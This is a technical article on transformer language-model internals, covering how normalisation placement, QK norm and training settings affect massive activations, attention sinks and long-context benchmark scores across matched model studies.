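Sun and colleagues first traced the process through finished Llama and Qwen models. It starts with the first token. Each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. Softmax gives it a weight of 1, and the attention sublayer becomes a fixed linear map:

$$F_{\text{attn}}(x_1)=\sum_h W_O^h W_V^h\,\tilde x_1$$

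Here $\tilde x_1$ is the first token's normalised vector and $h$ counts the heads. The map is the same in every prompt, so training can shape it to push any first token towards one particular direction. When placed first, 99.65% of the vocabulary produced a massive activation in Llama 2 7B, and 98.40% did in Qwen 2.5 7B. The few exceptions were mainly rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed from their initial values. Full stops and newlines can produce massive activations too, because in the early layers they attend mostly to themselves and so behave like a first token.

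An early feed-forward sublayer then amplifies that direction. When the input to its gate is large and positive, SwiGLU in effect multiplies two linear functions of the same vector. Output channel $k$ is approximately

$$y_k\approx\tilde x^\top U_k\,\tilde x,\qquad U_k=\sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\,W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}W_{\text{up}}^{(i)\top}$$

where $i$ counts the hidden units. In a few channels, $U_k$ is unusually large and responds mainly to one direction. Suppose that its gain along this direction is 1 and that the model has a width of 4,096. A normalised vector has a squared length of 4,096, so the output is $4096\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the vector and the direction. A token with a cosine of 0.1 gets an output of 41, and a token with a cosine of 0.9 gets 3,318. Most tokens have almost no component along this direction, but the first token has a large one.

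The residual stream carries the large value forward, because later sublayers only add to it. Near the end of the network, another feed-forward sublayer cancels most of it.

### From massive activation to attention sink

The massive activation reaches the next attention sublayer through the input norm. Suppose the first token's residual stream has a value of 3,000 in one channel, 1,000 in another, and about 1 in each of the other 4,094. Its RMS is 49.4, so RMSNorm with a gain of 1 turns these values into 60.7, 20.2 and about 0.02. The small values, which distinguished this token from others, are now 2% of their former size. The ratio between the large channels is nearly the same in every token with a massive activation, so all these tokens enter attention as almost the same vector.

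A constant vector produces a constant key, so a head can learn queries that point towards that key and use the token as a default place for attention that isn't needed elsewhere. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that the first token's keys in Llama 3 8B are shorter than other tokens' keys, and attract attention because of their angle to the queries. The first token's values are also short, so a head that attends to that token adds very little to the residual stream.

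Once a massive activation is large enough, increasing it further makes little difference to the sink. If both large values in the example quadruple, the ordinary channels shrink from 0.02 to 0.005, but they were already negligible.

So why does training make the values so large? Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, give a reason based on the backward pass. Attention weights carry gradients back to the tokens that received the attention, so the gradient at token $s$'s value vector is

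$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,g_t$$

where $a_{ts}$ is the attention that token $t$ pays to token $s$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at $t$'s attention output. If 1,000 later tokens each give the first token a weight of 0.5, and their gradients agree, the first token receives 500 times the gradient of one token. The input norm divides gradients by the stream's RMS as they pass back through it. A massive activation raises that RMS and so protects the rest of the stream from the excess.

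To test this, Chen and colleagues trained matched Pre-LN models with 0.3 billion and 1 billion parameters, and changed how gradients flow through the value vectors. Massive activations shrank, but attention sinks remained. They got the same result at the smaller size in a control that changed only the gradients, not the forward computation. Gradient pressure therefore seems to be a cause of massive activations in Pre-LN models, in addition to any use they have in the forward pass.

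### Changing the norms

Sun and colleagues' baseline is a Llama-style Pre-LN model with 32 blocks, a width of 4,096 and 32 heads per block. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of web text, then retrained it many times, changing one group of settings each time.

They report two measures of the model's internals. The first is the largest activation, meaning the greatest absolute value they observed on a sample of text. The second is the sink ratio, adapted from the work of Gu and colleagues. For each head, it starts from the average attention that position $k$ receives in a sequence of $T=64$ tokens:

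$$\alpha_k=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_{t,k}$$

A head has a sink if some position in the first half of the sequence has an $\alpha_k$ above 0.3, and the sink ratio is the share of heads that have one. The model has 1,024 heads, so a ratio of 46.0% means about 471 of them. The ratio doesn't measure how strong the sinks are, so a head that gives 31% of its attention to the first token counts the same as one that gives it 95%.

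| Normalisation | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Peri-LN | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Output norm with QK norm | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| Pre-LN with DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

Peri-LN cut the largest activation by a factor of 7.3, while the sink ratio fell by only 1.3 percentage points, or about 13 heads. Activations shrank because RMSNorm limits the size of each sublayer's output. With a gain of 1, no entry in that output can exceed $\sqrt{4096}=64$, so a single sublayer can't write a value in the thousands. Reaching 520 would take at least nine sublayers writing to the same channel, unless the learned gains grow. Since Peri-LN keeps Pre-LN's input norms, this comparison measures the effect of adding norms rather than moving them.

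Peri-LN's perplexity corresponds to a loss about 0.03 lower than Pre-LN's. This advantage is smaller than in Kim and colleagues' runs but larger than in the other studies that compared the two.

The Peri-LN result alone doesn't prove that sinks can form without massive activations, because 520 is still very large. If the other 4,095 channels have a typical size of 2, a value of 520 makes up 94% of the vector's squared length, compared with 34% for a value of 92. At 520, normalisation still turns the token into a nearly constant vector.

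The DynamicTanh model is better evidence. DynamicTanh squashes each channel separately, so a large value in one channel can't shrink the others, which rules out the mechanism described above. Yet the model had the highest sink ratio of the four. It still used the first token as its sink, so it must have made that token recognisable in some other way.

The model with the smallest activations differs from Pre-LN in more than norm placement, because it adds QK norm as well as replacing the input norms with output norms. Sun and colleagues describe it as a variant of sandwich norm that normalises queries and keys instead of the sublayer's input, and it appears to be the Olmo 3 design. They conclude from its small activations that massive activations exist mainly to influence queries and keys.

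QK norm can reduce outliers without changing where the norms are placed. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) reports that adding it to a 290-million-parameter Pre-LN model cut the ratio of the largest channel's average size to the median channel's from 28.3 to 6.8. The gradient account suggests that removing the input norm also contributes, because the gradient from the value vectors then no longer shrinks as the stream grows, so a massive activation gives less protection. These runs don't show how much of the drop to 92 comes from each change.

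These runs don't include Post-LN, but Gu and colleagues compared it with Pre-LN in models with about 60 million parameters, trained on 5 billion tokens. The sink ratio was 18.2% for Pre-LN and 13.5% for Post-LN. Massive activations appeared in the Post-LN model only immediately before each norm, which then removed them, so a researcher who recorded only the normalised stream would miss them.

### How large the confounds are

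Sun and colleagues also changed the training recipe and other parts of the architecture from the same baseline, so their runs show how the effect of normalisation placement compares with the effects of the usual confounds.

| Change to the Pre-LN baseline | Largest activation | Multiple of baseline | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 1 | 46.0% |
| Peri-LN | 520 | 0.14 | 44.7% |
| No weight decay (baseline 0.1) | 12,275 | 3.2 | 33.8% |
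| 200 billion training tokens | 1,848 | 0.48 | 63.3% |
| Quarter of the learning rate | 1,447 | 0.38 | 18.6% |
| GELU instead of SwiGLU | 3,369 | 0.88 | 69.3% |
| Heads of length 64 instead of 128 | 2,112 | 0.55 | 37.7% |
| Maximum context of 256 instead of 4,096 | 5,411 | 1.4 | 42.1% |
| No loss on the early positions | 38,470 | 10.1 | 13.0% |

Adding output norms had a bigger effect on the largest activation than any single ordinary change to the recipe, but differences in recipe can add up. The largest activation in the Pre-LN model trained without weight decay on 100 billion tokens was 6.6 times that in the Pre-LN model trained with weight decay on 200 billion, a difference nearly as large as the effect of Peri-LN.

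Normalisation placement affects attention sinks much less than confounds such as the activation function and the number of training tokens. Switching to GELU changed the sink ratio by 23 points and doubling the training tokens changed it by 17, while switching to Peri-LN changed it by 1.3. A difference in sink ratio between two published models is therefore almost no evidence of a difference in placement.

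The feed-forward results also suggest that the gate is less important than its mechanism implies. A GELU sublayer has no gate to multiply two projections together, yet the model using it produced a massive activation almost as large as the baseline's. Even a model with no feed-forward sublayers reached 637, by accumulating the value over several layers. SwiGLU's quadratic amplification can therefore produce a massive activation, but a Pre-LN model can also develop one without it. The choice of gate can still matter. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced SwiGLU with a version whose gate can't exceed 1, and the largest activation in their 2-billion-parameter model fell from about 6,000 to 1,300.

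Sun and colleagues varied context length by changing the range of positions on which they computed the loss. Reducing the maximum from 4,096 to 1,024 or 256 tokens left the sink ratio between 42% and 46%, so ordinary differences in context length seem to have little effect on sinks, at least in this range. But when they computed the loss only from position 1,024 onwards, the sink ratio fell to 13.0% and the largest activation rose tenfold. Starting from position 2,048 reduced the ratio to 1.2%.

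They infer that sinks mainly help heads attend to nearby text. But the sink ratio is measured on sequences of 64 tokens, and these models were never trained to predict anything in the first 64 positions, so part of the collapse may come from measuring them on inputs unlike those they trained on. The tenfold rise is also unlikely to be a confound in practice, since developers normally train on every position.

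Weight decay, learning rate and token count are therefore the first things to check when activations are seven times larger in one published model than in another. Developers of open-weight models don't always publish all three. In Reblitz-Richardson's panel, the top channel was far less dominant in Olmo 3 than in Qwen or Llama, as expected from these runs. But Qwen and Llama also differed from each other by nearly a factor of two, even though both use Pre-LN.

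All the models Sun and colleagues trained are variations on one Llama-style design. They report one result per setting, with no repeated seeds, so the variation between seeds is unknown. A maximum is particularly noisy because it depends on a single value, but a factor of 7.3 is still unlikely to be chance. Even the lowest Pre-LN figure in their learning-rate sweep, 1,447, is nearly three times the Peri-LN figure. The 1.3-point difference in sink ratio could easily be chance.

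The runs were also short, at about 14 tokens per parameter. The appendix lists 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, which would total only 10 billion, so the step count is probably missing a zero.

### How massive activations rise and fall during training

In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) recorded activations throughout the training of Pre-LN models with 51 million to 380 million parameters, and found that large channels grow, peak and then decline. This probably explains why doubling the training tokens halved the largest activation, even though Kim and colleagues saw the residual stream of a Pre-LN model grow exponentially early in training.

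To find the cause of the decline, the researchers continued training a 51-million-parameter model from near its peak, with and without weight decay, on the same batches. With weight decay, the median activation fell by 11%, even at a constant learning rate, whereas it kept rising without weight decay.

McClendon and colleagues explain the peak as a balance between two forces on the weights that write to a channel. The optimiser's updates lengthen these weights, and weight decay shortens them in proportion to their length. Let $m$ be the size of the activation and $\lambda$ the weight-decay coefficient. If $m$ is proportional to the length of the weights, and the push from the optimiser weakens as $1/m$, growth stops when

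$$\frac{c}{m}=\lambda m,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m_{\text{peak}}\propto\lambda^{-1/2}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Quadrupling the weight decay should therefore halve the peak. The measured exponent was between −0.51 and −0.57 for coefficients from 0.05 to 0.4. This agreement is not a test by itself, because they chose the $1/m$ form to fit it. But the same form implies that the weights should lengthen with the square root of training time before the peak, and they did.

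The formula has no finite peak when $\lambda$ is zero, which fits the 12,275 that Sun and colleagues found without weight decay. The decline after the peak could also explain why they found smaller activations at 200 billion tokens. If so, more training can make massive activations larger or smaller, depending on whether the model has passed its peak, and correcting for a difference in token count requires knowing whether it has.

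The two studies agree only in part. The 11% fall was in the median activation, while the massive activation only levelled off at a constant learning rate. The results for the learning-rate schedule also point in opposite directions. In the 51-million-parameter model, lowering the learning rate over time made the median fall more steeply. At 7 billion parameters, the largest activation ended up smaller when the learning rate was kept at its maximum, at 2,870 instead of 3,818.

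McClendon and colleagues also found that which channels carry massive activations depends on the seed. The largest activation was in channel 207 in one of their runs and channel 263 in another. Three seeds of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model had no channel in common among their top three. Comparing the same channel number across separately initialised models is therefore meaningless.

How researchers summarise the activations also matters. In one layer, the largest activation peaked and then declined, while its ratio to the median kept rising because the median fell faster. Reporting only the ratio would have missed the decline. When researchers removed large channels one at a time, the gradient at the sink token varied in inverse proportion to the RMS of the whole token, as the gradient account predicts, and the largest channel had no special role. A placement study should therefore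 report the token's RMS and the median as well as the largest value.

### By-product or useful part?

Sun and colleagues consider massive activations a by-product of Pre-LN, because their models reached the same perplexity without them. Qiu and colleagues argue that large outliers are useful during training. They mainly study a related phenomenon they call a residual sink, a fixed channel with large values at almost every token, whereas a massive activation appears at only a few tokens.

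In their account, the model uses an outlier as a volume control. A large value in one channel raises the vector's RMS, so the norm shrinks all the other channels. Let $r$ be the outlier's size as a fraction of the vector's length. If the learned gain on that channel is close to zero and no other gain exceeds 1, the normalised vector has an RMS of at most about

$$\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

This is 0.44 when $r$ is 0.9, and 0.14 when $r$ is 0.99. The model can weaken everything else a sublayer receives by adjusting one channel. In one of their models, the gain on the outlier channel was as low as 0.004, so the outlier itself had almost no direct effect on the sublayer.

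To test whether training needs these outliers, Qiu and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Pre-LN models on 120 billion tokens and capped the values in the residual stream. A cap of 1,000 raised the final loss by 0.006 and caused frequent loss spikes, and a cap of 100 made training diverge. Peri-LN kept activations below 1,000 without hurting performance in the 7-billion-parameter runs, but its output norm rescales a sublayer's whole output, whereas a cap changes only the values that exceed it. The other channels therefore stay small too, and a smaller outlier can still dominate the vector.

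The two studies' results for DynamicTanh conflict: it did not raise the loss in the runs by Sun and colleagues, but raised it by 0.259 in those by Qiu and colleagues. The learning rate may be the reason. Qiu and colleagues trained their RMSNorm baseline at 0.0043, but DynamicTanh diverged at 0.001 and trained only at 0.0005. Sun and colleagues used 0.0003 for both, which may have been low enough to hide the problem. If so, rescaling by outliers matters mostly because it lets a model train at a high learning rate. Training an RMSNorm model at 0.0005 in the Qiu setup would show how much of the gap comes from the learning rate alone.

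In these studies, models stopped relying on outliers when they had an explicit gate. Sun and colleagues gave each attention head a gate controlled by the token's current vector, which lowered the sink ratio to 6.4% and the largest activation to 186 without changing perplexity. Qiu and colleagues added a small gate after every norm in a model that already had gated attention. This cut the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and lowered the loss by 0.006. Outliers can therefore be useful in a standard Pre-LN model, but they aren't necessary in every design.

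Vemula goes further and argues that models rebuild massive activations because they need them. Vemula split the residual stream in two, with one part for intermediate work and a protected part from which the model makes its prediction. If massive activations came from one stream doing both jobs, the protected part should have stayed free of them. Instead, an outlier appeared there, 3.4 times as large at the first token as on average.

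This shows that a separate stream for the answer doesn't remove the outlier, but it doesn't show that the model needs the outlier. In the ordinary 290-million-parameter Pre-LN model, the main outlier was no larger at the first token than elsewhere, which makes it look more like a residual sink than a massive activation. The Pre-LN model with QK norm reached a similar perplexity even though its main outlier was much weaker at the first token than elsewhere.

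## Can placement be separated from the choices that usually come with it?

Every output-norm model in the comparisons so far also has QK norm, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of output norm. Bertsch and colleagues came closest to separating the two with OlmPool, a set of 26 matched models. They could compare output norm with Pre-LN only when both had QK norm, because models with output norm but no QK norm failed to train. In those comparisons, placement had no consistent effect on how well the models handled long texts.

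### The 26 models

The models have between 7.0 and 8.1 billion parameters. All were trained on the same 140 billion tokens in the same order, with the same tokeniser and learning-rate schedule.

Bertsch and colleagues then extended the context length of all 26 models. Developers usually pretrain on short sequences and train on long ones afterwards, because attention compares every token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of compute when sequences are long. The models mark position with RoPE (rotary position embedding), which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. The team slowed these rotations so that distant tokens produce angles closer to those used in pretraining. They then trained each model on another 10 billion tokens, in contexts of 64K (about 65,000 tokens), while lowering the learning rate to zero. Training the 26 models took about 170,000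 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s.

The models in the pool differ in four features that affect attention and vary between well-known model families. The first is normalisation, which is either Pre-LN or output norm, with or without QK norm.

Another such choice is grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. The Llama 3 design has 32 query heads and 8 key–value heads, so while generating text it stores a quarter as many keys and values as it would if each query head had its own set.

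Sliding-window attention saves memory by limiting some layers to nearby tokens. Bertsch and colleagues used the Olmo 3 pattern, in which three of every four layers attend only to the last 4,096 tokens.

The last feature is the pretraining context length, which was either 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. Shorter sequences train faster but give the model less practice with distant text.

### Long-context scores and ordinary loss

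The main outcome was the score on HELMET at a length of 32K tokens. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) covers seven kinds of task: answering questions from retrieved passages, citing sources, ranking passages by relevance, learning a classification from many examples, answering questions about whole books, summarising, and recalling planted facts. Many developers had relied on recall alone, usually a "needle in a haystack" test that hides one sentence in a long filler text. Yen and colleagues evaluated 59 models and found that these recall tests don't reliably predict performance on realistic tasks.

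In one HELMET task, the model answers a trivia question using a set of Wikipedia passages. One passage contains the answer, and the others are search results for the same question without it. Adding more of these other passages makes the test longer without changing the question. Most prompts also include worked examples, so the test can be used on models that haven't been trained to follow instructions. Bertsch and colleagues left out the tasks that need another language model to grade long answers.

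HELMET scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4, and almost no measure taken on short texts predicted them well. The table gives each measure's $R^2$, the share of the variation in HELMET scores that a straight-line fit accounts for.

| Measure | $R^2$ with HELMET at 32K |
|---|---|
| Loss at the end of pretraining | 0.29 |
| Loss at the end of context extension | 0.06 |
| Perplexity on WikiText, the best of 11 held-out texts | 0.39 |
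| Average of 16 short benchmarks | 0.17 |
| HELMET at 8K, before extension | 0.32 |

Part of the reason is that the models hardly differed on short texts. Much of the variation was noise, since changing only the initial weights could move a short-context benchmark score by up to 58% of its range across the pool. Even so, these results limit what loss comparisons of placement can show, because two placements with the same loss could still differ by many points on long texts.

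### The missing combination

Walsh and colleagues adopted output norm and QK norm together for Olmo 2. In their tests, neither change gave good results alone, but together they made training steadier. The spike score, which is the percentage of gradient norms at least seven standard deviations from the recent average, fell from 0.108 to 0.069. Olmo 3 kept both norms.

When Bertsch and colleagues replaced the pair with ordinary Pre-LN in the Olmo 3 design, the HELMET score rose by about 6 points. The model in between suggests that this gain does not mean Pre-LN is better than output norm for long texts. The table gives HELMET scores at 32K for the Llama 3 design, which has GQA and full attention, and the Olmo 3 design, which has sliding windows and no GQA.

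| Normalisation | Llama 3 design | Olmo 3 design |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN without QK norm | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| Pre-LN with QK norm | 51.4 | 46.3 |
| Output norm with QK norm | 48.5 | 47.5 |
| Output norm without QK norm | no finished run | no finished run |

In the Olmo 3 design, adding QK norm to the Pre-LN model lowers the score by 7.4 points, and then moving the norms to the sublayer outputs raises it by 1.2, so QK norm accounts for the whole net loss of about 6 points. In the Llama 3 design, adding QK norm lowers the score by 1.0 point, and moving the norms lowers it by another 2.9.

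Placement therefore helps in one design and hurts in the other, and both differences are small compared with the noise. Four pairs of models in the pool differ only in their initial weights, and the scores within each pair differ by 1.2, 3.6, 3.9 and 4.5 points. These numbers support Bertsch and colleagues' conclusion that placement alone has an inconsistent effect.

They also conclude that QK norm accounts for the vast majority of the difference between these runs. That is true of the Olmo 3 design but not of the Llama 3 design, where placement accounts for 2.9 of the 3.9 points.

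The effect could be real even though it is inconsistent. Averaged over the two designs, Pre-LN scores 0.85 points higher than output norm. If pairs that share their initial weights vary as much as pairs that don't, the 95% interval runs from about −6 to +8 points. Two pairs of models are too few to rule out an effect of several points in either direction.

Results on RULER, a set of artificial retrieval tasks that are harder versions of the needle test, also suggest that output norm may be slightly worse at retrieval. With QK norm in both models, Pre-LN scored 5.7 points higher than output norm at 32K in the Llama 3 design and 1.7 points higher in the Olmo 3 design. It also scored higher in both designs at the four other lengths, which ranged from 4K to 64K. These ten comparisons involve only two pairs of models, so they are much weaker evidence than ten independent comparisons would be.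 But pairs that differ only in initial weights differ by at most 3.9 points at 32K, which is less than the gap in the Llama 3 design.

Because the model in the empty row diverged, the total effect can be split into a QK-norm effect and a placement effect only by adding QK norm first and then moving the norms. These runs therefore can't measure how placement affects scores without QK norm. Placement has no clear effect on long-context scores once QK norm is present, but it does determine whether a model without QK norm trains at all, since Pre-LN trains and output norm doesn't.

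### What QK norm does by itself

Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues (2025), in *Rope to Nope and Back Again*, were the first to report that QK norm can harm long-context performance. They trained 8-billion-parameter models at Cohere on 750 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on a mix of short and long texts. Two of the models differed only in QK norm.

| Measure | Without QK norm | With QK norm |
|---|---|---|
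| Validation loss | 1.52 | 1.53 |
| MMLU | 48.55 | 48.21 |
| HellaSwag | 73.74 | 73.68 |
| Needle test at 65,536 tokens | 9.82 | 7.93 |

As in OlmPool, the results are nearly identical at short context but differ more at long context. Yang and colleagues also measured attention from the last tokens of the prompt. The model with QK norm put less attention on both the needle and the first ten tokens, and more on the filler.

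Their explanation is that QK norm discards the lengths of the queries and keys. The score that attention gives a pair of tokens depends on

$$q\cdot k=\|q\|\,\|k\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the query and the key. A longer query multiplies all of that token's scores, which concentrates its attention on the best match. Suppose a head has vectors of length $\sqrt{128}$, the needle's key has a cosine of 0.5 with the query, and 32,767 other tokens have a cosine of 0. The needle's score is 5.7, and softmax gives it 0.9% of the attention. If the query were twice as long, the score would be 11.3 and the share 71%. Without QK norm, a token can lengthen its query when it needs to find something specific. With QK norm, the model can only adjust a gain that applies to every token.

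Models use these lengths when they have them. In *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026) swapped the lengths of the keys between sequences in trained 190-million-parameter models, leaving the keys' directions unchanged. Loss rose by 0.188 in the model without QK norm and by 0.0001 in the model with it. But a model can evidently learn to predict ordinary text about as well without the lengths. In matched 7-billion-parameter models, Tao and colleagues measured a validation loss of 2.89 without QK norm and 2.90 with it.

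Studies disagree about whether QK norm makes attention flatter. Flatter attention has higher entropy, a measure of how widely the attention weights are spread. At 128,000 tokens, Yang and colleagues measured an entropy of 14.14 with QK norm and 7.62 without it. If these figures are in bits, as their size implies, they correspond to spreading attention evenly over about 18,000 tokens with QK norm and about 200 without it. Bertsch and colleagues found the opposite in OlmPool, where models with QK norm had lower entropy. The two studies used different texts and averaged over heads in different ways, which may explain the disagreement, but flatter attention has not yet been established as the reason for the harm.

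They do agree that QK norm weakens attention sinks and reduces attention to the needle. Across OlmPool, models with stronger sinks scored higher on long texts ($R^2$ = 0.38), but a model may not need a strong sink. With QK-MAP, an alternative to QK norm designed by Tao and colleagues, the first token received 9% to 13% less attention than with ordinary attention, and the model still distinguished relevant text from filler more sharply. Their test prompts were at most about 600 tokens long, though, so the result may not hold at 32K.

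QK-MAP could also help with the missing combination. It computes queries and keys from sines and cosines of learned projections of the input $x$:

$$\Phi(x)=\big[\cos(xW+b),\ \sin(xW+b)\big]$$

Since $\cos^2+\sin^2=1$ for every projection, $\Phi(x)$ has the same length however large $x$ becomes. A growing residual stream therefore can't directly inflate the attention scores under output norm. If output norm trains stably with QK-MAP, researchers could compare it with Pre-LN in a second setting, where neither model uses QK norm. Nobody seems to have tried this.

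### Which features compound

Bertsch and colleagues found that the four features together do more harm than their separate effects suggest. The table sorts some of the pool's models by feature to show where this happens. The scores are again for HELMET at 32K, and all the models were pretrained at 8,192 tokens without 8-bit arithmetic. The last column has two scores per row because Bertsch and colleagues trained those models from two sets of initial weights.

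| Normalisation | Neither GQA nor sliding windows | GQA only | Sliding windows only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN without QK norm | 54.4 | 52.4 | 53.7 | 44.8, 43.6 |
| Output norm with QK norm | 48.7 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 38.8, 35.2 |

In the first row, GQA alone lowers the score by 2.0 points and sliding windows alone by 0.7, but together they lower it by about 10. The pattern is the same in the second row, where the separate drops are 0.2 and 1.2 points and the combined drop is about 12.

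One possible reason is that GQA and sliding windows both reduce the number of key–value heads that cover the whole context, and so the number of places where a model can look up distant text. A model with 32 layers and 32 key–value heads per layer has 1,024 such heads. GQA alone reduces this to 256, and so do sliding windows alone, since only 8 layers keep full attention. Using both leaves 64, which may be too few even if 256 is enough.

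Sliding windows can also lower scores substantially without GQA. In one pair of models pretrained at 4,096 tokens, both with output norm and QK norm, sliding windows lowered the score from 42.9 to 35.0. The window was 4,096 tokens long, so it excluded nothing during pretraining, and the two models should have been almost the same until their context was extended. The harm must then have come from extending a model that had never trained with a window that excluded tokens.

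Replacing Pre-LN with output norm and QK norm lowers long-context performance by 5.7, 3.9, 6.2 and about 7.2 points across the four columns, so the effect hardly depends on the other two features. The average drop is 5.8 points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 10, based on the four pairs that differ only in initial weights. The pool therefore gives good evidence that the two norms together harm long-context performance, but much weaker evidence of how much each contributes. The direct measurements of QK norm's effect are the 1.0 and 7.4 points above, and noise on this scale could produce their average of 4.2. Much of the case against QK norm rests on the results of Yang and colleagues.

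Bertsch and colleagues also predicted each model's score from how many of four harmful features it has: QK norm, GQA, sliding windows and a short pretraining context. Normalisation placement isn't one of these features. The count had an $R^2$ of 0.67, or 0.61 when they predicted each model's score from the other 25 models, and did better than a regression with a separate effect for each feature.

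The lowest score in the pool, 29.9, belongs to a model with GQA, sliding windows, output norm and headwise QK norm. A model that differs only in having layerwise QK norm and different initial weights scored 42.7. Headwise QK norm is unlikely to explain the 12.8-point gap, because it lowered the score by only 0.6 points in the one pair that isolates it. The lowest score may be due partly to unlucky initial weights, so the headline range of 26.5 points probably overstates the effect of architecture alone.

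### What else differed, and how far the results hold

The models in the pool also differ in other ways. Models with and without GQA can't start from the same weights. GQA also removes parameters, which Bertsch and colleagues partly replaced by widening the feed-forward sublayers from 11,008 units to as many as 14,336. The totals still differ, and the best model in the pool is also the largest, at 8.1 billion parameters. The Qwen-like model has 36 layers instead of 32.

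The optimiser caused a subtler mismatch. It skips any training step with an abnormally large gradient, so the models missed slightly different parts of the data. Models with QK norm had fewer gradient spikes on average, so they probably skipped fewer steps. Skips were very rare and seem unlikely to have affected the scores much.

The two pairs that isolate placement are better matched than most of the pool. The models in each pair have the same initial weights, feed-forward width and total size. They also share the Olmo 3 learning rate, which could have favoured output norm.

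Bertsch and colleagues then checked whether the differences between designs would disappear with more training or another way of extending the context.

- They extended three designs (Llama 3, Olmo 3 and the worst in the pool) with 1 billion and 50 billion tokens as well as 10 billion. More extension helped all three, but the worst design after 50 billion tokens still scored below the Llama 3 design after 1 billion.
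- They pretrained the Olmo-like design and the worst one for up to 2 trillion tokens, extending each at several points along the way. The gap was smallest at 70 billion tokens and fairly steady from 140 billion onwards.
- They extended the Olmo-like, Llama-like and best models with YaRN, another method of adjusting RoPE, in two stages of 5 billion tokens at 32K and then 64K. All three scored lower than before, but their ranking stayed the same.

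These checks make it much more likely that the architectural differences would persist in fully trained models. They don't isolate the effect of placement, because none of them compares two models that differ only in where the norms are. The Olmo-like and Llama-like models differ in QK norm, sliding windows and GQA as well as placement.

### Why Llama 3 extends well

Researchers have developed most context-extension methods on Llama models, and Llama 3 in particular is easy to extend. Ai2's *OlmPool* (2026) explains that it had been hard to tell whether this was due to the architecture or to Meta's unreleased data. When all three designs were trained on the same Olmo data, the Llama 3 design scored 52.4, the Olmo 3 design 47.5 and the Qwen 3 design 46.9, so Llama 3's architecture is evidently enough to give it an advantage.

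Bertsch and colleagues go further and attribute the ease of extending Llama 3 primarily to its architecture. They may be right, but their runs can't show how much Meta's data adds, because none of their models were trained on it.

The Llama 3 design may not be the best available either. Ai2 reports that several designs in the pool beat it. The three that did led by 1.3, 2.0 and 4.0 points, but changing only the initial weights moved scores by up to 4.5 points, so any of these leads could be due to chance.

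Pre-LN is unlikely to explain Llama 3's advantage. The Qwen 3 design also uses Pre-LN, but it scored 5.5 points lower than the Llama 3 design and about the same as the Olmo 3 design, which uses output norm. Of the four features that Bertsch and colleagues counted, the Llama 3 design has only GQA. The Qwen 3 design adds QK norm, and the Olmo 3 design has QK norm and sliding windows.

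## Do results from small models hold for large ones?

A proxy experiment is a small or short training run used to predict what a larger or longer one would show. The matched comparisons of normalisation placement are all proxy experiments, since even the largest comparison trained models of about 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens, while developers train on trillions. Researchers can use such experiments to predict five things about large models: whether one design beats another, by how much, how several designs rank, whether a design trains stably, and whether it has abilities that appear only with size or long training. Small runs predict the direction of large effects fairly well but are much less reliable for predicting stability. One design that did well at 1.2 billion parameters failed to train at 3 billion.

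### Nineteen modifications at two sizes

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, retested more than 40 published changes to the transformer in one codebase, with fixed settings and a baseline of 223 million parameters. Most didn't help. Those that did were mainly small changes such as SwiGLU and RMSNorm, changes that added parameters or computation, and changes first developed in that codebase. To see whether tuning would help a change that had failed, they tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one block repeatedly. Only two improved on its initial loss of 2.40, and the best reached 2.265, worse than the baseline's 2.182. They didn't test normalisation placement, because by then every implementation they knew of had adopted Pre-LN.

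Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with their 19 newer modifications, testing all of them at 1.2 billion parameters and some at 3 billion. The baseline was a Llama-style Pre-LN model without QK norm. Models of both sizes trained on about 23 billion tokens at a peak learning rate of 0.0003, with no tuning for any design. At 1.2 billion parameters, six modifications raised the average accuracy over 12 benchmarks by more than two of the baseline's standard deviations, six lowered it by more than two, and seven fell in between. Only the gains from HybridNorm and from Softpick, which sets below-average attention weights to zero, remained significant after the Bonferroni correction.

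Zhao and colleagues then trained 12 of the modifications at 3 billion parameters, and three diverged. Of the nine that finished, seven were candidates for improvement and two were clear failures. The table shows the difference in average accuracy between each of the seven candidates and the baseline.

| Modification | Gain at 1.2 billion | Gain at 3 billion | Rank at 1.2 billion | Rank at 3 billion |
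|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | 0.0093 | 0.0095 | 1 | 6 |
| QK norm | 0.0053 | 0.0139 | 2 | 2 |
| Peri-LN | 0.0051 | 0.0099 | 3 | 5 |
| Squared ReLU instead of SwiGLU | 0.0049 | 0.0093 | 4 | 7 |
| Selective attention (heads can mask tokens) | 0.0045 | 0.0107 | 5 | 4 |
| QK norm and GeGLU | 0.0034 | 0.0169 | 6 | 1 |
| QK norm and selective attention | 0.0023 | 0.0118 | 7 | 3 |

All seven gains stayed positive, and the two failures stayed far below the baseline. This is weaker evidence than nine independent successes, because every comparison at 3 billion parameters uses the same baseline run. If none of the seven had a real effect, the baseline would still come last of the eight runs one time in eight. Chance is a less likely explanation given the size of the gap, since the baseline is about 0.009 below the worst of the seven, while the seven are within 0.008 of each other.

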